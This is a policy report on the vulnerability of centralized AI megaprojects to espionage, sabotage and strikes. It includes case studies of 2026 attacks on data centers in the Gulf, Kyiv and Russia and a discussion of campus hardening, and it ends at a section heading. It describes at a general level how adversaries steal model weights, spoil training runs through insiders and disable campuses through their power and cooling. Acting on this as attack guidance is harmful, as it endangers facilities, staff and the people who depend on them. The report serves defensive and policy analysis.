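# How vulnerable centralized AI megaprojects are to espionage, sabotage and attack

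## What is a centralized AI megaproject, and what can an adversary do to it?

A centralized AI megaproject is an effort to develop advanced AI that concentrates very large resources in one organization, one place, or one body of staff and secrets. Supporters often invoke the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. They expect a merged effort to move faster than several competing ones and to guard its secrets better. Critics answer that it would also give a rival state a single target to watch, infiltrate or strike. Both claims are too general, because a project can be centralized in one of these senses and dispersed in another, and because watching a project, stealing from it and bombing it are very different actions.

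### Compute, training and the campus

The scarce resource is compute, the capacity, mostly in specialized AI chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, the long computation that produces a model, thousands of chips each process a slice of the data and calculate how the weights should change to reduce the model's errors. The chips then combine their results, update the weights and start the next step, repeating this cycle for weeks or months in large runs. Each chip has to wait for the combined result before it can usefully start the next step, so developers have preferred to put the chips close together, with very fast links between them. This is the main technical reason why AI capacity is concentrated at single sites.

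Serving users, which means running the finished model to answer their requests, is less demanding in this respect. One request occupies a small group of chips, so a company can copy the weights to many data centers and answer each user from whichever has room. The loss of one serving site therefore slows the service but leaves the model intact. On the other hand, every copy of the weights is another place from which someone could steal them, and whoever copies the weights has the model, without having paid for the research that led to it. (The thief still needs chips to run it.)

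A campus is a group of data center buildings on one site that share power and cooling. Engineers measure the largest ones in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each campus has servers that hold the chips, a cooling system that removes their heat, a power supply that may combine a grid connection with on-site generators, and network links among the machines and to the outside world.

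*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries and finds that computing equipment, mostly chips, accounts for the large majority of capital spending. It estimates the life-cycle value of an American site of that size at roughly $10 billion, and describes such a site as large but no longer big enough for training at the frontier. For comparison, it estimates that OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts by December 2025. At that ratio, a gigawatt would power roughly half a million chips of the same generation.

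Their figures also suggest how much damage an adversary could do through delay alone. Opening a year late costs the model's American data center about $550 million, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. At full capacity, the site initially earns nearly $200 million a month, so keeping it idle for a few months would cause a serious financial loss even if no chips were damaged. A state racing a rival would care more about the lost months than the lost revenue, and financial models don't measure the strategic value of that time.

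### Three kinds of concentration

Concentration of organization means one company or agency decides what the chips do. Concentration of place means the chips are at one site or a few. Concentration of people and secrets means a single staff holds the code, methods and model weights.

AI compute can be concentrated in one organization without being concentrated in one place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but that compute is spread across data centers in many locations. A single site can also involve more than one organization. At New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon operates a very large cluster for Anthropic, a separate company that develops AI models. The cluster appears to contain more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined. A landlord could even lease neighboring buildings to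 competing developers, who would share no staff or secrets but would all go offline if the site lost power.

The Manhattan Project was a single organization under military command, but it ran major sites in New Mexico, Tennessee and Washington State, and it kept most of its workers from knowing what they were making. So a call for a new Manhattan Project leaves open how many sites there should be and how widely information should be shared. A government could merge several AI companies by law without moving any of their chips.

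### Four threats

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe hostile acts ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. They argue that rival powers already deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening such acts, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Whether or not they are right, the acts need to be considered separately because each exploits a different kind of concentration.

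Surveillance is observation from outside, through satellite images, building permits, power contracts, chip shipments and job advertisements. Concentration of place matters most here, because a gigawatt campus is conspicuous, while the same number of chips spread over twenty ordinary data centers looks much like a cloud business. Concentration of organization matters too, since a government that founds a single national project usually has to pass laws and budgets that rivals read. Surveillance yields limited information, since a photograph can show the size of a campus and the progress of construction, but not what the chips are computing.

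Espionage here means obtaining the weights, code, methods and plans that a project keeps secret. The project's location hardly matters, because someone who copies the weights through an employee's account gets the same file whether the training took place on one site or ten. The risk depends on how many people and machines can reach the secrets, and how much each can reach, so the concentration of people and secrets matters more than the concentration of sites. A small, closed staff is easier to vet, but a single member recruited by an adversary may know nearly everything.

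An adversary can approach a project through its suppliers and their customers as well as through its own staff. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report about a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that buys heavily from the chip designer Nvidia. According to the report, American intelligence officials had concluded that this person was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. If the officials are right, the approach went through a supplier and its customer, and physical security at a training campus would not have stopped it.

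Covert sabotage degrades or disables a project while the attacker stays hidden. The published strategic literature describes intrusions that spoil a training run, tampered equipment and recruited insiders. Much of this requires the same access as espionage, so the concentration of people and secrets again determines how much of the project one breach can affect. Concentration of place adds to the exposure where many machines depend on one power or cooling system. Concentration of organization makes the damage matter more, because if a country's only project has a failed run, no other project there has one under way. The victim may not recognize the sabotage, since large training runs suffer faults anyway, and engineers may spend weeks looking for a bug without realizing that somebody planted it.

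Strikes are open physical attacks by drone, missile or aircraft, and a project's vulnerability to them depends mainly on how much of it is in one place. Iran's military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure, including OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates. A strike destroys computing capacity and delays the owner, but the model survives if a copy of the weights is stored elsewhere, and the attacker does not gain a copy. Strikes are also the hardest of the four threats to deny afterwards, so an attacker has to weigh the risk of retaliation more than a spy does.

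### What pooling buys and what it exposes

The case for pooling is strong. A single project can put more chips behind one training run than any of its members could alone, and it can avoid repeating experiments that competitors have already done in secret. It can also afford better protection, and a government that owns or sponsors it has reason to lend its security services. Defenders have one perimeter to build and one set of rules to enforce, whereas several companies would each have their own weak points.

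The same concentration also creates risks, because an adversary can direct at one project everything it would otherwise have divided among several. A rival that sees a government gather its country's best chips and researchers into a single effort may also conclude that the government is seeking dominance, and may act sooner and more harshly than it would against a handful of commercial firms. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) predicts that pooling compute would speed up development but that bureaucracy would offset some of the gain. It reaches no conclusion on whether better security would outweigh the stronger motive to attack.

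These gains and costs come from different kinds of concentration. The security gain comes mostly from keeping people and secrets within one closed group, while the exposure to bombing comes from putting the chips in one place. The speed gain comes from having one organization allocate the chips, and it requires a single site only to the extent that a training run does. If distant sites can work on one run without losing much efficiency, a country could merge its developers, guard the secrets tightly and still leave an attacker no decisive target. If they cannot, gaining the speed means accepting the exposure. In either case, the merger itself would still signal the country's intent.

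### What exists in late 2026

The best-known proposal for a national project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that reports to Congress every year on how trade with China affects American national security. On November 19, 2024, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk, the commission issued 32 recommendations. The first urged Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, dated November 18, has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology from the chip wafer to the model weights.

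The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in late 2025, is the government program that most resembles the proposal, at least in its rhetoric. Commentary at its launch likened it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy leads the effort, which aims to build AI tools and a computing platform that speed up scientific research. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion after a year. Companies had pledged another $2.5 billion, partly as compute and access to models, and about 70 organizations had joined a consortium around it. Its director, Darío Gil, said that money was limiting its impact. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

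Genesis is also spread out by design. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reports that the first selection included nearly 300 projects, from a call for proposals that reached all 50 states. Genesis coordinates a great deal of science, but it doesn't concentrate the country's frontier developers or their chips.

Two further steps in the autumn of 2026 left the companies separate. On September 29, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models, which *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts among the voluntary responses to that month's alarm about AI. Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". This is a task force that coordinates federal policy and reports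 to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the government, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), but it has no mandate to build a model.

AI computing is concentrated mainly in private companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP. The federal commitments to Genesis are roughly one percent of that sum. Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" were already underway, estimate that the original Manhattan Project consumed 0.4 percent of GDP. The comparison is rough, since the companies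 also buy chips to serve paying customers, but it puts private spending well above the wartime project's as a share of GDP. Companies have announced campuses of several gigawatts, and they build quickly. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts at Abilene running in thirteen months.

State-backed sites outside the United States lag behind, with the Emirates as the main exception. France and Australia plan gigawatt-scale projects, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that these will at best match what industry leaders built years earlier. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest for its "AI Gigafactories" in June 2025, but a year later no construction had started.

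China's AI efforts are harder to assess from outside, but its demand for chips does not look like that of a single national project. American officials had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy or assemble servers with one of Nvidia's advanced chips. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records that list 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two competing technology firms. None of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, so the records indicate who wanted to buy chips, not who has them.

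Based on public evidence, neither country has merged its frontier developers into one project. A classified project could exist without appearing in these accounts, but it would have to get its chips, power and researchers from the same limited supply as everyone else.

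## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026?

Before 2026, attacks on data centers came mostly over the internet, with exceptions such as the Russian missile that destroyed the Ukrainian government's backup data center in Kyiv in February 2022 (RTVI, *«Скорбная Data»*, 2026). In 2026, Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine all hit data centers from the air in two separate wars. Most of the buildings belonged to telecom operators or to cloud and hosting companies, which rent out storage and computing power. Two of the Russian sites also held supercomputers for training AI models. Planners of AI campuses can learn from how the buildings failed, how long the repairs took and what the owners lost for good.

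### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February, and Iran answered their airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Two days later, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" the two Emirati facilities and warned that recovery would be prolonged.

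Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the company's alerts to customers. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and firefighting then caused water damage. A drone could therefore ruin equipment it never hit, because everything in a hall depends on the same roof, power feed and fire suppression system.

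The outage disrupted bank payments and ride-hailing across the region. AWS stopped charging customers in the affected areas. Waiving the March bills alone cost an estimated $150 million, according to an April article reposted on a blog (reallyducksoup, 2026). This second-hand figure excludes the cost of the buildings and servers.

Iran attacked again while AWS was repairing the sites. WTOP's *Los centros de datos de IA se han convertido en blancos fáciles* (2026), a CNN report in Spanish, describes an attack on the Bahrain data center on April 30 and a missile attack on July 21. Satellite images showed extensive damage there. In mid-September, six and a half months after the first strikes, the Wall Street Journal reported that the complexes in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still barely working and that AWS had given no firm date for finishing the repairs.

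On September 15, AWS told customers that it could not restore data and resources hosted only at two of the damaged facilities. It said most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", clusters of one or more data centers, and sells services that keep running when one zone goes down. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, quotes AWS's admission that the damage "spanned multiple Availability Zones" and exceeded what these services are designed to withstand.

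This failure matters well beyond Amazon. Keeping copies in neighboring zones protects against accidents, because a fire or burst pipe in one building rarely coincides with one in the next, but an enemy can hit both on the same night. Customers with a copy in another country lost time and money, while those with copies only in the local zones could lose everything.

### Did Iran choose these sites?

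By one account, Iran targeted the data centers deliberately. Early in the war, its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the data analysis company Palantir. After the July 21 attack, a statement on Telegram said Iran had struck the Bahrain facility again because Amazon supplies cloud services to American military intelligence. Amazon does share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Mehr News, an Iranian news agency, has since published *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* (2026), which calls it legitimate to target data centers that support American military operations.

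The other account, *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, is more cautious about Bahrain in March. It describes the two hits in the Emirates as the first deliberate attack on a large data center in war, but says it is unclear whether Iran also meant to hit the Bahrain site. AWS reported only a strike nearby. The drone may have missed the data center, or it may have been aimed at something else, since Iran was firing at many places in the Gulf that day.

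The evidence that Iran hit the data centers in the Emirates deliberately is good but not conclusive. Two direct hits on two buildings of the same company on the same day are unlikely to be an accident. But Iran's most explicit explanation came in July, and a government that hit something by chance may later claim it did so deliberately. By the summer the question mattered much less in practice, because Iran was openly threatening such sites and attacking one of them again.

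Iran's stated reason for the attack was a cloud provider's work for an enemy's armed forces in a current war, not fear that Amazon was about to build a dangerous or dominant AI, which limits how far the case can be generalized. Outsiders cannot easily check such a claim. In iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*, Andrew Reddie, a public policy scholar at the University of California, points out that data centers can hold military and commercial information at once, with no label to distinguish the two. Lawyers disagree about when this mixed use makes a data center a lawful target, but in practice it gives an attacker a justification for striking nearly any large cloud company.

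By CNN's count, Iran and the United States had between them hit at least five data centers in the region by August, including one in Iran that the United States struck.

### Russia's September campaign against Kyiv

Russia damaged one important Ukrainian data center in July and began hitting such facilities systematically in September. The sequence below comes from RTVI's chronology, which draws partly on claims by the Russian defense ministry, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*.

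| September 2026 | What Russia struck | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| By the 17th | BeMobile, a large commercial data center; De Novo, another; buildings of the mobile operator Kyivstar | Short failures at cloud companies renting space; most services moved to backup sites |
| About the 20th | BeMobile again, after reports of repairs | Claimed by the Russian defense ministry |
| 23rd | The New Telco and United DC data centers | About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet trouble |
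| 24th | Parkovyi, often described as Ukraine's largest data center; Kyivstar | Faults at a large bank |
| 25th and 26th | Datagroup; Cosmonova, twice | Several television channels off the air |
| 27th | Vodafone and Omega Telecom | Claimed by the Russian defense ministry |

Russia said the sites gave the Ukrainian army communications and computing power. Its mocking name for the campaign appears in the headline of Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The attacks continued into October, when the owner of dline.ua confirmed that Russia had destroyed its Kyiv data center, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026).

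A Russian strike destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian company that registers domain names and hosts websites (Stokel-Walker, 2026, in Scientific American). Stokel-Walker dates the strike to September 23, and the Kyiv Independent dates it to September 24. The company's staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one in twenty customers was affected, because MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to replace its Ukrainian machines.

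The arrangement was expensive. Olshansky says his company in effect doubled its available capacity to prepare for an attack. It also didn't work instantly, since right after the strike MiroHost could not say when it would restore service. Olshansky doubts physical protection would have helped, because no fire suppression system can cope with a direct hit by a bomb, missile or drone, and he considers deep burial unrealistic.

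Russian strikes on two companies within a day of each other show how much depends on preparation. The telecom company Datagroup said that customer data was safe and every service was still running from backup sites, in a statement reproduced in *Russia continues attacking data centres* by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. Cosmonova's data center shut down after two strikes in two days. The station Novyny.Live suspended broadcasting and the video players on the public broadcaster's website stopped working, because Cosmonova ran them. UNN's *The Cosmonova data center in Kyiv ceased operations after a Russian strike* (2026) reports that the company later announced the site would not reopen, while its engineers moved what they could elsewhere.

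Few operators had prepared as Datagroup and MiroHost had. Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents an internet exchange point in Ukraine, told the Kyiv Independent that duplicate equipment and sites abroad limit the damage from any one strike, but that many providers can't afford them. Cost also deters customers in peacetime. Doug Madory, who analyzes internet traffic at the security company Infoblox, says in Stokel-Walker's article that cloud providers already sell ways to spread work across distant regions, but that many customers don't use them because of the expense and technical difficulty.

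The Ukrainian government retaliated and promised better protection for data centers. Its digital minister told Reuters that the country was moving digital infrastructure underground.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's five major data centers in four days. Yandex is Russia's largest technology company. It runs the country's main search engine, a cloud service that many other Russian businesses depend on, and taxi, payment and delivery apps.

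Drones first hit the data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on October 8. They started a fire, and Yandex stopped operations there. The data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* leaves open whether the target was the plant, the data center or both. On October 9 drones disabled several modules of the data center in Kaluga, and on October 11 an attack completely shut down the one in Vladimir. These two strikes make it much less likely that Ukraine was targeting only the plant in Sasovo.

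Ukraine did not formally claim the strikes, but President Volodymyr Zelensky came close. On the day of the first strike, he said, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," and added that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and Ukraine was responding, according to *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (The Free Press Journal, relaying Reuters).

Yandex had enough spare capacity to cope with an accident at one data center, but repeated attacks used it up. After the Sasovo attack, the company said its main consumer services were working, although users complained of trouble with mail, file storage and payments, and it advised cloud customers to move to other zones. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) reports that after the Vladimir attack, Yandex called its remaining capacity "unstable", declared its cloud platform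 to be in emergency mode and told customers to use any other recovery plans they had. Someone who knows the company's systems told the Russian news site The Bell that losing one data center need not be critical, losing two causes serious problems, and losing three can endanger the core services, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

On October 14 a drone hit a data center at Balakovo, in the Saratov region, belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main domestic rival in AI. The site was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which is consistent with a senior Sberbank executive's statement that the attack did not affect operations. Four days later, during a mass attack on the Leningrad region, a drone hit a data center of the social media company VK, which said its services stayed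 up.

Repairs took weeks where Yandex could shift work to other machines, and longer where it needed new ones. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) summarizes a broadcast in which the company's engineers described the repairs. They restored payments and transfers first and credit products later, and had the key services back only by the end of October. They set up a new cloud zone in 13 days, which by their account normally takes months. To restore file storage, they rebuilt racks of drives and then reassembled damaged files from surviving fragments. During the outage, Yandex Taxi drivers took orders by phone and received addresses by text message.

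Yandex reported more permanent data loss in its cloud business than in its file storage service, which kept copies of each file at several sites. By the end of November, the company had restored access to 99.99 percent of the file storage data and had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was gone. On November 10, it said that it had recovered 97.16 percent of cloud customers' data and that the other 2.84 percent was beyond recovery, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The equipment was too badly damaged, and the affected customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used the backup tools lost nothing. Yandex has not said how many customers lost data, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026). Yandex has since turned backups on by default for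 new virtual machines.

The hardware will take longer to replace. Four days after the first strike, the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted an industry source who expected deliveries of replacement equipment to take up to six months, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Sanctions make the delay worse because most of the equipment has to come from abroad. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that at the end of October Yandex withdrew its financial forecast for the year, which had projected revenue growth of about 20 percent, and said it was still assessing the damage. Inc. Russia also reports that the company plans to spread its infrastructure over more places.

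### What became of Yandex's supercomputers

Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers built around Nvidia's A100 chips. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. They are the only machines used mainly to train AI that are known to have been in the path of the 2026 strikes. What happened to them therefore matters more to the question of AI megaprojects than the lost cloud data does, but the accounts conflict.

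Immediately after the Sasovo fire, Yandex said it could not yet confirm whether the equipment there could be restored. The independent Russian outlet T-Invariant reported on October 12 that all three machines might be out of action. Three days later, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), a T-Invariant investigation reported that the outside air used to cool the servers had carried soot into the racks and caused short circuits. It said cleaning would take up to half a year and replacing the A100s would take years. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* also considered the machines unlikely to have survived, based on the size of the fire.

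Yandex did not comment until October 26, when it said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). It said they would continue training language models once they were back online.

Neither version comes with evidence that outsiders can check. T-Invariant relied on the known layout of the sites and interviews with specialists, and its soot mechanism is plausible, but it only suggests what probably happened inside the racks. Yandex could inspect the racks, though it had strong commercial reasons to give good news. Still, it admitted to permanent data loss two weeks later, when it could have stayed vague, and its flat statement that the machines are intact would be embarrassing if its next models failed to appear. Its account is better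 supported, though only moderately. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said in mid-October, before Yandex had spoken, that nobody really knew the extent of the damage, but that it was presumably considerable because two data centers were still switched off. His remarks appear in Mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր*.

Even by Yandex's account, its supercomputers were still offline on October 26. The company had therefore lost at least two weeks of training on all of them at once, and then needed more time to install them elsewhere. No loss of AI chips has been confirmed. The claim that the strikes set Russian AI back by years depends on the chips being ruined, which Yandex, the only party that has seen them, denies.

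Yandex says that it moved three supercomputers out of the data center within about two and a half weeks. Martin writes that data centers are hard to defend partly because they cannot move, which is true of the buildings but not always of the equipment inside. The three supercomputers were small by current standards. The largest, Chervonenkis, was the world's 19th most powerful supercomputer in 2021 and now ranks 101st. Moving the contents of a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips would be much harder, and the owner would need another site with enough power and cooling ready.

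### How far this carries over to a training campus

The published counts add up to at least eighteen sites or operators: five or more data centers in the Gulf region by August, at least eight Ukrainian companies after September 23, and about five data centers in Russia in October. The real total is probably higher, since these counts leave out the Ukrainian sites that Russia hit before September 23. None was the main training site of a leading AI developer. The closest case is Yandex, which is far behind the leading developers. Sberbank says Russian developers trail American and Chinese ones by six to nine months, while the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of as much as three to five years.

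The attackers also differed from the rival great power that planners of a national AI project worry about. Two great powers did strike data centers in 2026, Russia in Kyiv and the United States in Iran, but both were attacking the infrastructure of much weaker opponents they were already fighting. Iran and Ukraine relied mainly on drones. A great power trying to destroy a rival's training campus could send heavier weapons and more of them. It would also face much stronger defenses and risk retaliation by a nuclear-armed state, which may be why nobody has tried. The 2026 cases are therefore weak evidence of how likely such an attack is, and they probably understate the physical damage it would do.

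Some of this evidence applies fairly well to AI megaprojects. The buildings were easy to put out of action, but the data and computers inside were much harder to destroy. A handful of drones stopped all work at Sasovo and Vladimir, yet Yandex recovered most of the data and, by its own account, all of its supercomputers. For an AI developer that also stores its weights elsewhere, the lasting loss would be computing capacity. MiroHost had prepared for such a loss by paying for a second set of machines, which is feasible for a web host. But the first gigawatt of the Emirati campus costs about $30 billion, so a spare of that size would strain even the richest companies unless it earned money from other work in the meantime.

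Repair times are harder to apply to AI megaprojects. Yandex restored its key services in about three weeks because it could shift them to other data centers, but a developer with only one campus would have nowhere to shift a large training run. The six months that Kommersant's source expected for new equipment reflects sanctions on Russia. An American or Emirati buyer would not face those sanctions, though it would still have to wait for chips and transformers, which are in high demand. AWS had ample money and faced no sanctions, yet its Gulf sites were barely working after half a year. However, it was trying to repair buildings within range of an enemy that kept attacking.

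### The Emirates rethink their campus

The strikes have changed at least one AI megaproject. The Emirates had planned the largest AI campus outside the United States, covering 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other American companies as partners.

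In April Iran's armed forces published a video that warned of an attack on Stargate UAE, with a map of the supposed building site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Iran appears to have got the location right. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which is on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The location had not previously been public, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

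The September 11 report relies on six anonymous sources, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said that the 5-gigawatt campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Emirati officials had begun to review their plans soon after Iran started firing on the Gulf. They were considering air defenses, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. They were also considering building some facilities underground or, for the most sensitive data, inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a final plan, or how much time and money the changes would add.

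The companies gave no sign of retreating. OpenAI reported good progress. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, but that the specifics were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. This doesn't quite contradict the anonymous sources, who said the first phase would go ahead at its present site with some added protection against air attack.

However, dispersing the project would protect capacity that the Emirates haven't built yet. The part that stays where it is will get chips first, with 200 megawatts due to start running in 2026, and Iran has already published a map of it. Until the other sites exist, the country's AI computing will be about as concentrated as under the original plan.

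Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the expected main tenant in Abu Dhabi, had still not signed a lease and that the deal was apparently on hold, according to the Russian state agency Prime's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026). OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Prime's headline, that OpenAI has suspended its plans, goes further than the quoted passage supports. The lease may be unsigned because OpenAI fears for its chips, or because it is using the war to bargain for better terms. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were reconsidering projects because insurers were reluctant to take on certain risks.

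OpenAI has not withdrawn from the UAE. On November 2 it announced a multi-year partnership with G42 and ADNOC, the Emirati state oil company, to use OpenAI's models to plan oil production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The deal covers software and does not determine where the chips will go.

In October, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. He repeated the threat against AI data centers at the start of December, according to Warwick's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (2026). TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) reports that he told CNN Iran had drawn up a list of American economic targets in the region.

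## Can a large AI campus be hardened against attack?

The protective measures that the Emirates are considering for their AI campus would each stop some attackers but not others. Fences, guards and a few cheap additions can make a campus hard for a saboteur or a small armed group to attack. Stopping a hostile state's drones requires air defenses, which companies don't own. A great power with many missiles could probably disable any gigawatt campus above ground, and burying one could delay the developer by years.

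### Why a campus is hard to protect

In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin attributes the vulnerability of data centers to their immobility, size and tightly integrated systems. Data centers have averaged about 100,000 square feet, roughly a Manhattan city block, and those that train frontier models can be much larger. Most data centers are above ground and hard to conceal.

Power and cooling equipment gives attackers more to target. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so a gigawatt campus has to remove about a gigawatt of heat around the clock. Much of the equipment for power and cooling stands outdoors or on roofs because it is bulky and needs moving air. This includes generators, cooling units and transformers, which step the grid's high voltage down to a level the buildings can use. Power lines and substations may lie miles beyond the fence,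 on land the campus owner doesn't control. An attacker can therefore stop the chips without reaching them, although chips that have only lost power will usually work again once it returns.

Fire can turn an outage into a permanent loss. In 2021 an equipment failure started a fire at an OVHcloud data center in France, taking about 3.6 million websites offline. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (War on the Rocks, 2025), published before anyone had bombed Amazon's data centers, used the fire to show what physical damage could do to a facility without a backup elsewhere.

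Operators have mostly prepared for attackers on foot or in vehicles. Martin told Stokel-Walker that most of the industry's security standards focus on restricting physical access. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost, who lists blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry, cameras, fences and vehicle barriers as the usual measures. Companies installed them to protect against car bombs and smuggled explosives. Protecting against missiles, he said, "has not been the top priority."

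No security standard exists specifically for AI data centers, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and recommends that Western governments develop one. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reports that operators either treat AI infrastructure like an ordinary data center or improvise their own controls. The gaps it lists include the lack of rules for protecting model weights and of a common vocabulary for incidents such as poisoned training runs. Closing those gaps would help against theft and hacking but would do little to stop drone attacks.

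### The Gladstone assessment

A 2024 inspection suggested that it might take little to defeat these protections. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports a year's work by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data center executives. In November 2024 they toured a data center that housed AI clusters for a large cloud company, along with former special forces and intelligence personnel who were there to judge how well it would withstand a hostile state.

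The team found the security uneven. Staff made it hard to photograph the data halls, for example, but other weaknesses went unaddressed. One former operator judged that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. When the team asked the site's security lead how long repairs would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris conclude that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of service for more than six months. They also say that simple, cheap additions to the site would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

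Outsiders can't check much of this. The published version blacks out the method and the component, and nearly all the sources are anonymous. Nobody carried out the attack, even as an exercise, and the repair time is one man's spoken estimate for one site. Harris and Harris also wrote to persuade Washington to start building secure facilities at once. The repair estimate has since become more believable, because Amazon's Gulf sites have taken longer than six months to repair, though under repeated attack. The price is believable too. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, similarly asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out.

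### Screens, nets and jammers

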